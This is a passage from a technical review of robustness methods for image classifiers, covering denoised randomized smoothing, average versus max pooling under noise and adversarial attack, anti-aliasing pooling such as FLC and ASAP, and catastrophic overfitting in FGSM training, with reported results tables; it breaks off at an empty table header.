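Later methods mostly try to limit the effect of denoising errors. *DiffSmooth* (2023) denoises each copy, then smooths again locally around the result, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight earlier methods. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) return to denoising in many steps, but guide the process with the image and prove a certificate for the whole sequence. They report that this can improve clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

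Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's worst mistakes. They add random noise to a training image and denoise it. They then adjust the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, denoise the image again, and train the classifier on the result. This is adversarial training applied to the noise instead of the image.

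They claimed the highest certified accuracy so far on ImageNet:

| Method | Test images | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Each figure uses the best σ for that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The last row is based on only 100 test images, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way at 74%, so the lead over 71.1% could be chance. The differences at radii of 2 and 3 are larger and harder to explain by chance.

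Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran Carlini and colleagues' method with the same smaller classifier they used for their own method, and trained it further on denoised images. This certified 68% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at a radius of 3. Training on the worst mistakes therefore gained 6 or 7 points over training on ordinary mistakes.

On CIFAR-10, their method certified 46.6% of images at a radius of 1.0, about twice the 22% certified in 2019. At a radius of 0.25, it certified 69.6%, less than the 79.3% that Carlini and colleagues had reached with their transformer after additional training. Methods that handle strong noise well are not always the best choice for small radii.

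These improvements all still require classifying thousands of noisy copies. Lin and colleagues propose replacing most of that work with a calculation. Their program runs the network once on the clean image and uses its slopes there to estimate how noise would change the features just before the final layer. From this it derives an approximate distribution of class probabilities, then samples from that distribution instead of classifying noisy images. They report that, without training on noisy images, their method achieves higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices.

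They also argue that the certificate remains valid, but it depends on an approximation that the original does not need. Slopes at the clean image predict the effect of small changes, but at σ = 0.25 the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image about 14 units, far enough that a deep network may behave quite differently. The confidence bound accounts for random variation in the samples, but not for error in the distribution they come from.

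## What average pooling and max pooling do to small perturbations

Randomized smoothing averages over thousands of runs of a network, while average pooling averages neighbouring values within a single run. Average pooling takes almost no computation, but it removes only some perturbations. Max pooling lets different perturbations through. A window of four values is enough to work out the main differences.

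### One window of four values

Take again the window of 1, 3, 2 and 6, with its average of 3 and maximum of 6. If the four values change by δ₁ to δ₄, the average changes by

(δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄) / 4.

Suppose the changes to the four values are independent noise with standard deviation σ. Their sum has variance 4σ², and dividing the sum by 4 divides its variance by 16. The noise in the average therefore has variance σ²/4, a quarter of the noise variance in each value.

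An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can move the average by at most 0.5, for example by adding 0.5 to each of the four values, which raises it from 3 to 3.5. Averaging therefore halves the largest effect of an ℓ2 perturbation. For a window of k values, it multiplies that effect by 1/√k. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can add 1 to every value, which raises the average by the full 1, so averaging gives no protection against a uniform shift.

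The maximum cannot change by more than the largest change to any single value. But under either budget the attacker can raise the 6 to 7, so max pooling gives no worst-case reduction in either norm. It does limit some attempts to lower its output. If all four values are 6, the attacker must lower all of them to lower the maximum, and an ℓ2 budget of 1 brings it down only to 5.5. Raising the maximum still requires changing only one value.

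For the same reason, random noise tends to raise the maximum. Among four equal values, the one with the highest noise becomes the output. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculated the resulting errors for windows in which all the clean values are equal:

| Window | Average pooling, mean squared error | Max pooling, upward bias | Max pooling, mean squared error |
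|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.25σ² | 1.03σ | 1.55σ² |
| 3 × 3 | 0.11σ² | 1.49σ | 2.56σ² |
| 4 × 4 | 0.06σ² | 1.77σ | 3.41σ² |
| 6 × 6 | 0.03σ² | 2.12σ | 4.72σ² |

Average pooling has no bias, and its error shrinks as the window grows. The error of max pooling grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of values in the window. On flat windows, max pooling is worse than keeping only the value at one fixed position in each window, which would give a mean squared error of σ².

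The bias depends on the window, so the next layer can't remove it by subtracting a constant. It is almost zero when one value is much larger than the others, because noise then almost never changes which value is largest. With σ = 1, the noisy maximum averages about 6.03 for a window of four 5s and about 6 for a window of 1, 1, 1 and 6. Without noise, the maxima are 5 and 6, so the noise leaves almost no difference between the two windows' average maxima.

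These results hold for a whole layer if its windows do not overlap. The max pooling layer of ResNet-50 has 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, so one value can belong to four windows. If it is the largest in all four, changing it by ε changes four outputs by ε, and the total change in the output has an ℓ2 norm of 2ε. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) accounts for this repetition when it bounds the effect of a layer. For average pooling with the same windows and stride, a formula in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) gives an upper bound of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for 3×3 windows that do not overlap.

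### Which linear features average pooling deletes

Let a linear feature have weights a₁ to a₄ in one window, and let ā be their mean. Each weight is then ā plus a remainder, and the four remainders z₁ to z₄ sum to zero. The window's contribution to the feature is

a₁x₁ + … + a₄x₄ = 4ā · (average of the x values) + (z₁x₁ + … + z₄x₄).

The layers after pooling can compute the first term from the average alone, but they cannot recover the second, because two windows with the same average can have different values for it. Average pooling therefore removes any linear feature whose weights sum to zero within every window and keeps any whose weights are constant within each window.

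Most features have a part that average pooling preserves and a part that it removes. In a two-by-two window, for example, weights of 3, 1, 1 and −1 split into a preserved constant part of 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a removed remainder of 2, 0, 0 and −2. Pooling in two-by-two windows reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to 768, so three quarters of the directions in which an attacker could change the image no longer have any effect.

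Many of the deleted features are fragile, because photographs vary little in fine detail. But whether pooling deletes a feature depends on how its weights are arranged, not on its fragility. Pooling also deletes a bold pattern of stripes one pixel wide, which an attacker could not easily reverse. A faint feature with constant weights in each window survives with the same fragility r = ‖a‖/s, because pooling changes neither its weights a nor its standard deviation s over the original images.

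Unlike average pooling, max pooling doesn't remove the same patterns from every image, because the value it passes on depends on the image. Suppose a window holds 90, 60, 60 and 60, plus a faint checkerboard of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The average is 67.5 and the maximum is 91. If an attacker reverses the checkerboard, the average stays at 67.5 but the maximum falls to 89. If the underlying values were all 60, the maximum would be 61 with either checkerboard.

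Networks usually pool activations rather than pixels, so fine detail can affect the result even of average pooling. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 59 and 61. A kernel that subtracts each pixel from the next gives alternating values of +2 and −2. After the network sets the negative values to zero, the activations alternate between 2 and 0, with an average of 1. An attacker who makes the pixels alternate between 57 and 63 raises this average to 3, although the average of the pixels themselves is 60 in both cases. The rule about constant weights therefore describes which patterns of activations survive pooling, but those activations may already respond to fine texture in the image.

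### Signal relative to perturbation

Halving a perturbation doesn't help if the next layer doubles it. Suppose an image's score is m above the decision boundary, and a change of length 1 in the image can move the score by at most K, the Lipschitz constant. Then no change shorter than m/K can alter the label. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles both m and K, so m/K stays the same. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) uses this ratio to guarantee robustness against ℓ∞ attacks, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a robustness radius for general p-norms.

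A pooling layer is therefore useful only if it reduces the perturbation more than the signal. Compare a signal that fills a window with one that appears in a single position, both against a background of zeros:

| Signal | Pooling | Signal after pooling | Largest effect, ℓ2 budget ε | Largest effect, ℓ∞ budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Average | 1 | ε/2 | ε |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Max | 1 | ε | ε |
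| 0, 0, 0, 1 | Average | 0.25 | ε/2 | ε |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | Max | 1 | ε | ε |

When the signal fills the pooling window, average pooling has twice the signal-to-perturbation ratio of max pooling under an ℓ2 budget, but no advantage under an ℓ∞ budget. When the signal is a single strong value, max pooling's ratio is higher by a factor of 2 under an ℓ2 budget and 4 under an ℓ∞ budget.

Ordinary layers cannot easily imitate this strength of max pooling, as Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, showed. A network can compute the maximum of two values exactly with weighted sums and the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero:

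max(a, b) = ( ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b ) / 2.

A network can find the maximum of four values by taking the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results, but this needs another layer. Matoba and colleagues studied approximations that need less computation, for values between 0 and 1. Combining the maxima of all groups of three and adding a constant leaves an error of up to 1/8. Including all the smaller groups reduces the maximum error to 1/16, but the number of groups grows exponentially with window size.

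The difference matters most when one value in a window is much larger than the rest. Matoba and colleagues conclude that either such windows are uncommon in natural images or other design choices make up for the loss. Either would explain why newer classifiers do well with little or no max pooling.

A network could learn to average without a pooling layer by giving four neighbouring values equal weights. An average-pooling layer only fixes those weights in place, and training can partly undo the benefit elsewhere in the network. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) measured this by comparing average pooling with a strided convolution, which shrinks the grid by skipping positions.

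Networks usually start with random weights of typical size 1/√n for n inputs, or 1/2 for four inputs. An average of four values uses weights of only 1/4. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that each average over k values therefore reduces the gradients of an untrained network by a factor of √k. Three two-by-two average-pooling layers should make the gradients eight times smaller and reduce the effect of a small attack to about an eighth.

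Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of six convolutional layers and a pooling step after every second one. They trained 20 networks for each of three designs, which used average pooling, max pooling or strided layers. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all three. The networks with average pooling were the most robust, but less so than the theorem suggests. Their gradients were about ten times larger after training than before, which did not happen in the strided networks. The other layers had evidently become more sensitive, offsetting much of the reduction from pooling. The researchers did not find out why.

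### Random noise and 1,174 pretrained models

Kim and colleagues tested whether a network's design affects its resistance to Gaussian noise. They took all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public library of image classifiers, and measured their accuracy on ImageNet with and without noise. The noise had a standard deviation between 20% and 44% of the pixel range. They then ranked the models by accuracy in each condition and calculated

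rank difference = rank with noise − rank without noise.

A negative number means the model moved up the ranking when noise was added. One vision transformer that divides the image into patches 32 pixels wide rose from 1,075th to 569th place (−506), and a version with patches 16 pixels wide rose from 862nd to 487th (−375).

Kim and colleagues argue that the measure is fair because accuracy falls almost linearly as noise increases, so a model overtakes another when its accuracy falls more slowly. But a model that starts near the bottom has many more models to overtake than one that starts near the top. In this example, the two transformers lost almost the same amount of accuracy, 16.5 and 16.9 points, and the one with smaller patches was still more accurate under noise (62.2% against 58.4%).

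For another family of transformers, the rank difference even reverses the order given by accuracy:

| Patch width | Clean images | Noisy images | Drop in points | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | −27 |
| 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | −65 |
| 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | −327 |

The model with the largest patches lost the most accuracy and was the least accurate on noisy images. It still ranks as the most robust because it did well compared with models that started with similar accuracy. Someone choosing a classifier for noisy photographs would prefer the one with the smallest patches.

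With patches 16 pixels wide, the first transformer was less accurate on clean images when they were 224 pixels wide than when they were 384 pixels wide (79.2% against 81.1%), but it was more accurate on noisy images at the smaller size (62.2% against 60.2%). The rank differences of −375 and −152 agree with this.

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation in two theorems. If the first layer uses a kernel of width k that passes mainly low frequencies, the noise variance after it is at most a constant divided by k². A kernel that averages its k² inputs leaves exactly 1/k² of the noise variance, so doubling its width reduces the remaining variance to a quarter. The same rule applies, with s in place of k, to shrinking an image by a factor of s after a suitable low-pass filter. Shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels, a factor of about 1.71, leaves about 34% of the noise variance per pixel.

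The proofs are sound for such filters, but networks can learn other kinds. A kernel that detects edges or fine texture amplifies high frequencies, and Kim and colleagues ran their numerical checks only on averaging and Gaussian kernels. The rule for image size also applies only to noise present before the image is shrunk. Discarding fine detail also removes any label information it contains, which may be why the models with larger patches were less accurate on clean images.

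### Controlled tests of pooling under noise

The comparison of pretrained models provides little evidence about pooling, because models that pool differently usually differ in other ways too. Kim and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on five datasets, changing only the pooling layer near the start. This layer used max pooling, average pooling, or the value at one fixed position in each window. They trained every version without noise, then tested it with noise whose standard deviation was between 10% and 22% of the pixel range.

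They repeated the comparison with ResNet-50-D, a variant that has three small kernels at the start instead of one large one and already uses average pooling where later layers shrink the grid. Each figure is the accuracy on noisy test images, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | ResNet-50, max | ResNet-50, fixed value | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50-D, max | ResNet-50-D, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
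| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 47.8% | 53.6% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 26.0% | 31.1% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 55.3% |

Average pooling did better than max pooling in every comparison, but the size of its lead depended on both the images and the rest of the network. On aircraft, it led by about 16 points with ResNet-50 and 13 with ResNet-50-D. On birds, it led by only 0.7 points with ResNet-50, less than the standard deviation between runs, and by 5 with ResNet-50-D. On cars, it led by 9 points with ResNet-50 and only 0.5 with ResNet-50-D.

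Better accuracy on clean images does not explain the result for aircraft. ResNet-50-D's clean accuracy was 69.6% with average pooling and 68.8% with max pooling, a much smaller difference than under noise. On birds and cars, average pooling lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The theorem on flat windows does not fully predict these results either. It ranks taking the value at a fixed position above max pooling, but max pooling did better on three of the five datasets with ResNet-50 and on four with ResNet-50-D. Real activations often differ widely within a window, and then max pooling has less bias and can preserve a strong value that a fixed position would miss.

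Kim and colleagues also compared pooling in later layers. ResNet-50-C and ResNet-50-D have the same first layers, but ResNet-50-C later shrinks the grid by skipping positions, while ResNet-50-D averages them. On noisy images, ResNet-50-D did better on all five datasets, by 1.3 points on Caltech-101 and by 12.7 on cars. But a ResNet-50 with average pooling at every step that shrinks the grid did no better overall than one with average pooling only near the start.

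ResNet-50-S scored 5.5% on noisy aircraft images, compared with 26.1% for ResNet-50-C. Both skip positions in later layers, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps the wider first layers of ResNet-50-S.

A bound on sensitivity is not enough to explain robustness, as another finding shows. Kim and colleagues studied vision transformers from CLIP, which trains networks to match images with captions. Before classifying an image, these models divide the pixel values by about 0.26, while many others divide by 0.5. Switching one CLIP model to 0.5 and then training it further on pet photographs raised its accuracy on noisy ones from 70.2% to 77.3%.

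Kim and colleagues explain this with a Lipschitz bound that is up to 1.91 times larger for the smaller divisor. But dividing by a smaller number enlarges the image and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The improvement is real, but it must depend on how the trained network responds to the new scale.

All these experiments used random noise, and Kim and colleagues note that they did not study adversarial perturbations. Their theorem on pooling includes the worst-case ℓ2 factors, which are 1/√k for average pooling and 1 for max pooling. But these factors are weak evidence of a whole network's robustness to attack, because the other layers can adapt.

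### Average and max pooling under attack

The most detailed comparison under attack concerns the last pooling layer, which reduces each grid of activations to one number before the final classification. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They changed the strides of earlier layers to make the final grid larger or smaller, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

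| Final grid | Average, clean | Max, clean | Average, attacked | Max, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 78.5% | 79.4% | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| 4 × 4 (standard) | 82.6% | 81.5% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 84.1% | 81.1% | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| 16 × 16 | 82.7% | 78.6% | 55.0% | 50.2% |

In the standard network, average pooling and max pooling did almost equally well under attack, but the advantage of average pooling grew to nearly 5 points on the largest grid. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small vision transformer, where the gap under attack rose from 1.1 to 4.2 points when they halved the width of its patches.

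Xu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about random perturbations. If the changes in the grid are independent and average zero, their mean becomes smaller as the grid grows, while the largest change tends to become larger. An attack meets neither condition, because the attacker can push activations across the whole grid in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel the changes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are rarely independent in real networks, even with random noise.

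The difference in clean accuracy may also explain much of the gap. On the 8 × 8 grid, accuracy under attack was 66% of clean accuracy with average pooling and 65% with max pooling, so average pooling mostly raised accuracy overall rather than reducing the share lost under attack. On the 16 × 16 grid the shares were 66% and 64%, and in the standard network max pooling was slightly ahead.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that replacing max pooling with average pooling in the middle of the network improved robustness under several attacks, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to attacks changing which value in a pooling window is the largest. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits, PGD changed the position of the maximum in 40.9% of windows in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. These percentages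 don't directly measure damage, because the position of the maximum can change while its value stays almost the same.

Max pooling may still be better than some alternatives. In a short experiment they call preliminary, Matoba and colleagues found networks with max pooling more robust to attack than networks that approximated it with ReLU layers. They did not include average pooling in the comparison.

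## Downsampling, aliasing and pooling with a filter

Most pooling layers also shrink the grid, and shrinking can turn a fine perturbation into a coarse one. Suppose an attacker adds this pattern to a row of eight pixels:

+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1

Suppose a perturbation changes the brightness of eight pixels in a row by +1, -1, +1, -1, +1, -1, +1, -1. A layer that keeps every second value, starting with the first, passes on +1, +1, +1, +1. Max pooling over pairs does the same, while averaging each pair gives 0, 0, 0, 0. Without averaging, later layers receive what looks like a uniform increase in brightness, even though the row's average brightness has not changed, an error called aliasing.

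If the attacker starts the pattern with −1 instead, keeping every second value gives −1 throughout, so the attacker can choose whether to brighten or darken the smaller row. Max pooling gives +1 for either version, so on a flat area this attack can only brighten the row.

An attacker can put the harmful change in the pixels that downsampling keeps and use the discarded ones to hide it, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) point out in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*. In the row above, the −1s cancel the +1s for a person looking at the image, but the next layer never receives the −1s.

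### The condition for avoiding aliasing

The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem states when a grid can represent a signal correctly: there must be more than two samples for every cycle of the fastest wave. Keeping every second pixel leaves half a sample per original pixel, so only waves longer than four pixels come through correctly. If f is the frequency in cycles per pixel, the limit is 1/4. A wave with f between 1/4 and 1/2 does not disappear, but turns up with the frequency

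1/2 − f.

The alternating row has f = 1/2, so it becomes a constant, with frequency 0. A wave with f = 3/8 repeats every 2⅔ pixels and becomes identical to one that repeats every 8. Later layers can't distinguish the two, so the network has to remove the faster wave before it discards any pixels.

A convolutional network could learn to blur its feature maps before downsampling, since a kernel can blur as well as detect edges. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that an image classifier can in principle implement such filters but does not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers.

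### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, split max pooling into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. He added a blur between the two steps.

For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max pooling over pairs returns 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one pixel changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur that weights three neighbouring values by 1, 2 and 1 and divides the sum by 4, the two results are instead 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

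Averaging two neighbours is also a blur, but a weak one. It leaves a fraction cos(πf) of a wave's strength. The 1, 2, 1 blur is the same average applied twice, so it leaves cos²(πf), and the wider 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 blur leaves cos⁴(πf). For the two waves that subsampling confuses, this gives:

| Filter before subsampling | Strength left, 8-pixel wave | Strength left, 2⅔-pixel wave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
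| Average of two | 92% | 38% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 73% | 2% |
| Ideal filter | 100% | 0% |

Average pooling therefore removes the alternating row completely, but it lets through more than a third of a slightly slower wave, which then appears at a false, lower frequency. Wider blurs remove more of the aliasing but also weaken detail that the smaller grid could have represented.

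Zhang mainly wanted classifiers to give the same answer when an image shifts. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with the widest blur gave two randomly shifted copies of an image the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. Doubling the number of layers raised this rate by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though they discard information, and the widest one lowered the average error on corrupted images from 60.6% to 58.1%. Zhang left adversarial examples to future work.

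Even the benefit for shifts depends on the test. A revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that this kind of blurring had a relatively small effect in its own tests. For images unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted label up to 20% of the time.

### Cutting off the high frequencies

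A blur with only a few weights always lets through some of the waves it should remove. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLC pooling, which avoids this by removing the frequencies directly. It works as follows on a grid of 32 × 32 activations.

1. Apply the Fourier transform, which gives the strengths of 32 × 32 waves.
2. Keep the 16 × 16 lowest frequencies and discard the rest.
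3. Transform these back into a grid of 16 × 16 activations.

No wave above the limit remains, so none can turn into a slower wave. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) had already introduced a pooling operation with the same aim and proved that it is the best way to downsample without aliasing if the goal is to reconstruct the original signal.

The sharp cut has a side effect called ringing. An edge consists of many waves, and removing the fastest ones leaves ripples on both sides of it. If we treat the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 as repeating, FLC pooling turns it into about 0.25, −0.10, 0.75, 1.10. The ripples push two of these values outside the original range of 0 to 1.

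In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) reduce the ringing by fading out the higher frequencies before the cut. They multiply the wave strengths by a Hamming window, a smooth curve that falls from 1 at frequency zero to 25/46, or about 0.54, at the cut. The same row then becomes about 0.28, −0.02, 0.72, 1.02, so the overshoot shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. They call this method aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP). "Artifact-free" is a slight overstatement, since the example still has some ringing. The window also weakens waves that the smaller grid could have represented.

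### Aliasing from the activation function

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba showed that the ReLU also causes aliasing, so filtering before each downsampling step does not remove all the aliasing in a network. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and a polynomial of degree k can multiply the highest frequency in a signal by up to k. A polynomial of degree 4 approximates the ReLU with an error of less than 1% for normally distributed activations. The ReLU can therefore create frequencies about four times as high as those in its input, which may be too high for the grid to represent.

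To make room for the high frequencies that the ReLU creates, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba double the width and height of the grid and blur away the upper half of its frequencies before applying the ReLU. They then shrink the grid to its original size. They also blur before and after max pooling.

An attacker can produce activations with unusually strong high frequencies, for which even a small relative error matters, so as a second precaution they limit how many activations the ReLU can set to zero. If more than 40% of the values in a grid are negative, their quantile ReLU first adds the same constant to every value in the grid, just large enough that the ReLU doesn't cut off the top 60%.

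### Robustness without adversarial training

Changing only the pooling layers makes an ordinary network slightly more robust. Adding the changes to the ReLU has a much larger effect against weak attacks:

| Network and data | Change | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FLC pooling | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FLC pooling | PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 6.7% | 11.3% |
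| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ASAP | APGD, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 0.07% | 0.67% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Blurs and quantile ReLU | PGD, ℓ∞, strength 2 | 11.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Blurs and quantile ReLU | PGD, ℓ2, strength 2 | 8.9% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Blurs and quantile ReLU | PGD, ℓ∞, strength 8 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Blurs and quantile ReLU | PGD, ℓ2, strength 8 | 0.0% | 14.4% |

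PreAct-ResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Strengths 2 and 8 are on Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's scale, so the last four rows are not directly comparable with the others.

With FLC pooling, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.7%. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that removing aliasing is not enough and that networks also need adversarial training. The ImageNet result for ASAP supports this, because a change of one step in 255 still fooled the network on more than 99% of images.

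Accuracy under FGSM, the single-step fast gradient sign method, is misleading here. On the same ImageNet networks and at the same budget, ASAP raised it from 36.0% to 57.7%. Part of this difference may come from training, because Grabinski and colleagues trained the ASAP network themselves but compared it with a ready-made network. On CIFAR-10, where they trained both versions five times, ASAP raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 under APGD from 72.5% to 75.1% but lowered that of PreAct-ResNet-18 from 68.8% to 68.0%.

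Blurs and quantile ReLUs gave larger gains but lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6% to 48.5% on TinyImageNet. A simpler design with a single blur in front of the network kept 90.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and about 30% under the weaker attacks, but it gave no meaningful protection on TinyImageNet. ResNet-50 was clearly less robust with the blurs alone than with both blurs and quantile ReLUs. Most of the benefit came from changing the first two or three of the network's five blocks, where the grids are largest.

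### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks after adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also combined the changes with adversarial training. They trained ResNet-50 on equal numbers of clean images and images attacked with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, and changed only the first two blocks:

| Data | Network | Clean | ℓ∞, strength 2 | ℓ∞, strength 8 | ℓ2, strength 2 | ℓ2, strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
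| CIFAR-10 | Usual | 83.6% | 74.7% | 42.1% | 69.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 39.5% | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Usual | 55.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% | 48.1% | 26.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Anti-aliased | 57.0% | 45.6% | 15.5% | 55.0% | 47.1% |

The anti-aliased networks were much more robust to strong ℓ2 attacks but slightly less robust to strong ℓ∞ attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba call the ℓ∞ losses minimal, although accuracy on TinyImageNet fell by about a sixth. They suggest that adversarial training may already have fitted the network to the ℓ∞ attack used in training, while anti-aliasing helps against ℓ2 attacks, which training did not cover.

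This fits the arithmetic of average pooling, which reduces the largest effect an ℓ2 attack can have, but not the largest effect an ℓ∞ attack can have. Attacks on networks with FLC pooling mostly changed the broad structure of the image, which a filter does not remove.

The ℓ2 result on TinyImageNet needs confirmation with other attacks. Accuracy fell by only 10 points between clean images and the strongest ℓ2 attack, compared with 29 points for the usual network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used only FGSM and 20-step PGD. They argue that PGD is a strong test because their changes are fully differentiable, so the attacker can compute exact gradients. Even with exact gradients, 20 steps may still miss the worst perturbation.

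### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each update requires many attack steps. With PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues measured 115 seconds per pass through the training images for PGD and 27 seconds for FGSM. But after a number of passes of FGSM training, the network can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD while remaining accurate under FGSM, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Like the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack, it then resists only the attack used in training.

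Grabinski and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and changed only the downsampling. The results for PreAct-ResNet-18 were:

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Usual, with early stopping | 82.9% | 61.7% | 11.8% | 3.8% | 17.4% |
| Zhang's blur | 86.2% | 78.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
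| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 64.2% | 12.1% | 5.9% | 19.7% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 38.4% | 36.7% | 55.6% |

The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget was 0.5. Wavelet pooling keeps the low-frequency part of a different decomposition of the image. Early stopping tests the network on a few images with a multi-step attack after each training pass and ends training when accuracy drops.

The network with the usual downsampling was almost as accurate under FGSM as on clean images, but its accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack. Only FLC pooling prevented this collapse. It also prevented the collapse in the larger WideResNet-28-10, where accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack was 38.4% with FLC pooling and 28.5% with early stopping.

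On CIFAR-100, none of the networks collapsed, and FLC pooling made much less difference than on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.1% to 15.4% in the ℓ∞ norm and from 25.7% to 26.3% in the ℓ2 norm. Wavelet pooling did better in the ℓ2 norm, with 27.5%. Most of the large gain on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from preventing the collapse.

The extra transforms raised the training time from 27 to 35 seconds per pass, still less than a third of the time for PGD training. On ImageNet, FGSM training with FLC pooling gave 63.5% clean accuracy and 27.3% under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. An earlier network trained with a fast FGSM method reached 55.6% and 26.2%, so the improvement was mainly on clean images. The best PGD-trained network in the comparison had similar clean accuracy, 64.0%, but reached 35.0% under attack.

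### Whether aliasing causes the collapse

The first evidence linking aliasing to lost robustness was a correlation. In *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) measured aliasing by shrinking each grid of activations in two ways, as the network does it and with all frequencies above the limit removed, then adding up the differences in strength at each frequency. They report that adversarially trained networks have much less aliasing than ordinary ones, and that aliasing rises when a network overfits to the adversarial examples it was trained on.

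The experiments with FLC pooling found the same rise during catastrophic overfitting. They are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the downsampling and the collapse disappeared. But Zhang's blur also reduces aliasing, and networks that used it still collapsed. Either a little remaining aliasing is enough to cause the collapse, or FLC pooling prevents it in some other way.

Later results make the link less certain. For the ASAP paper, Grabinski and colleagues trained each network three times with FGSM and measured its accuracy under PGD, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the three runs:

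| Network | Usual downsampling | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
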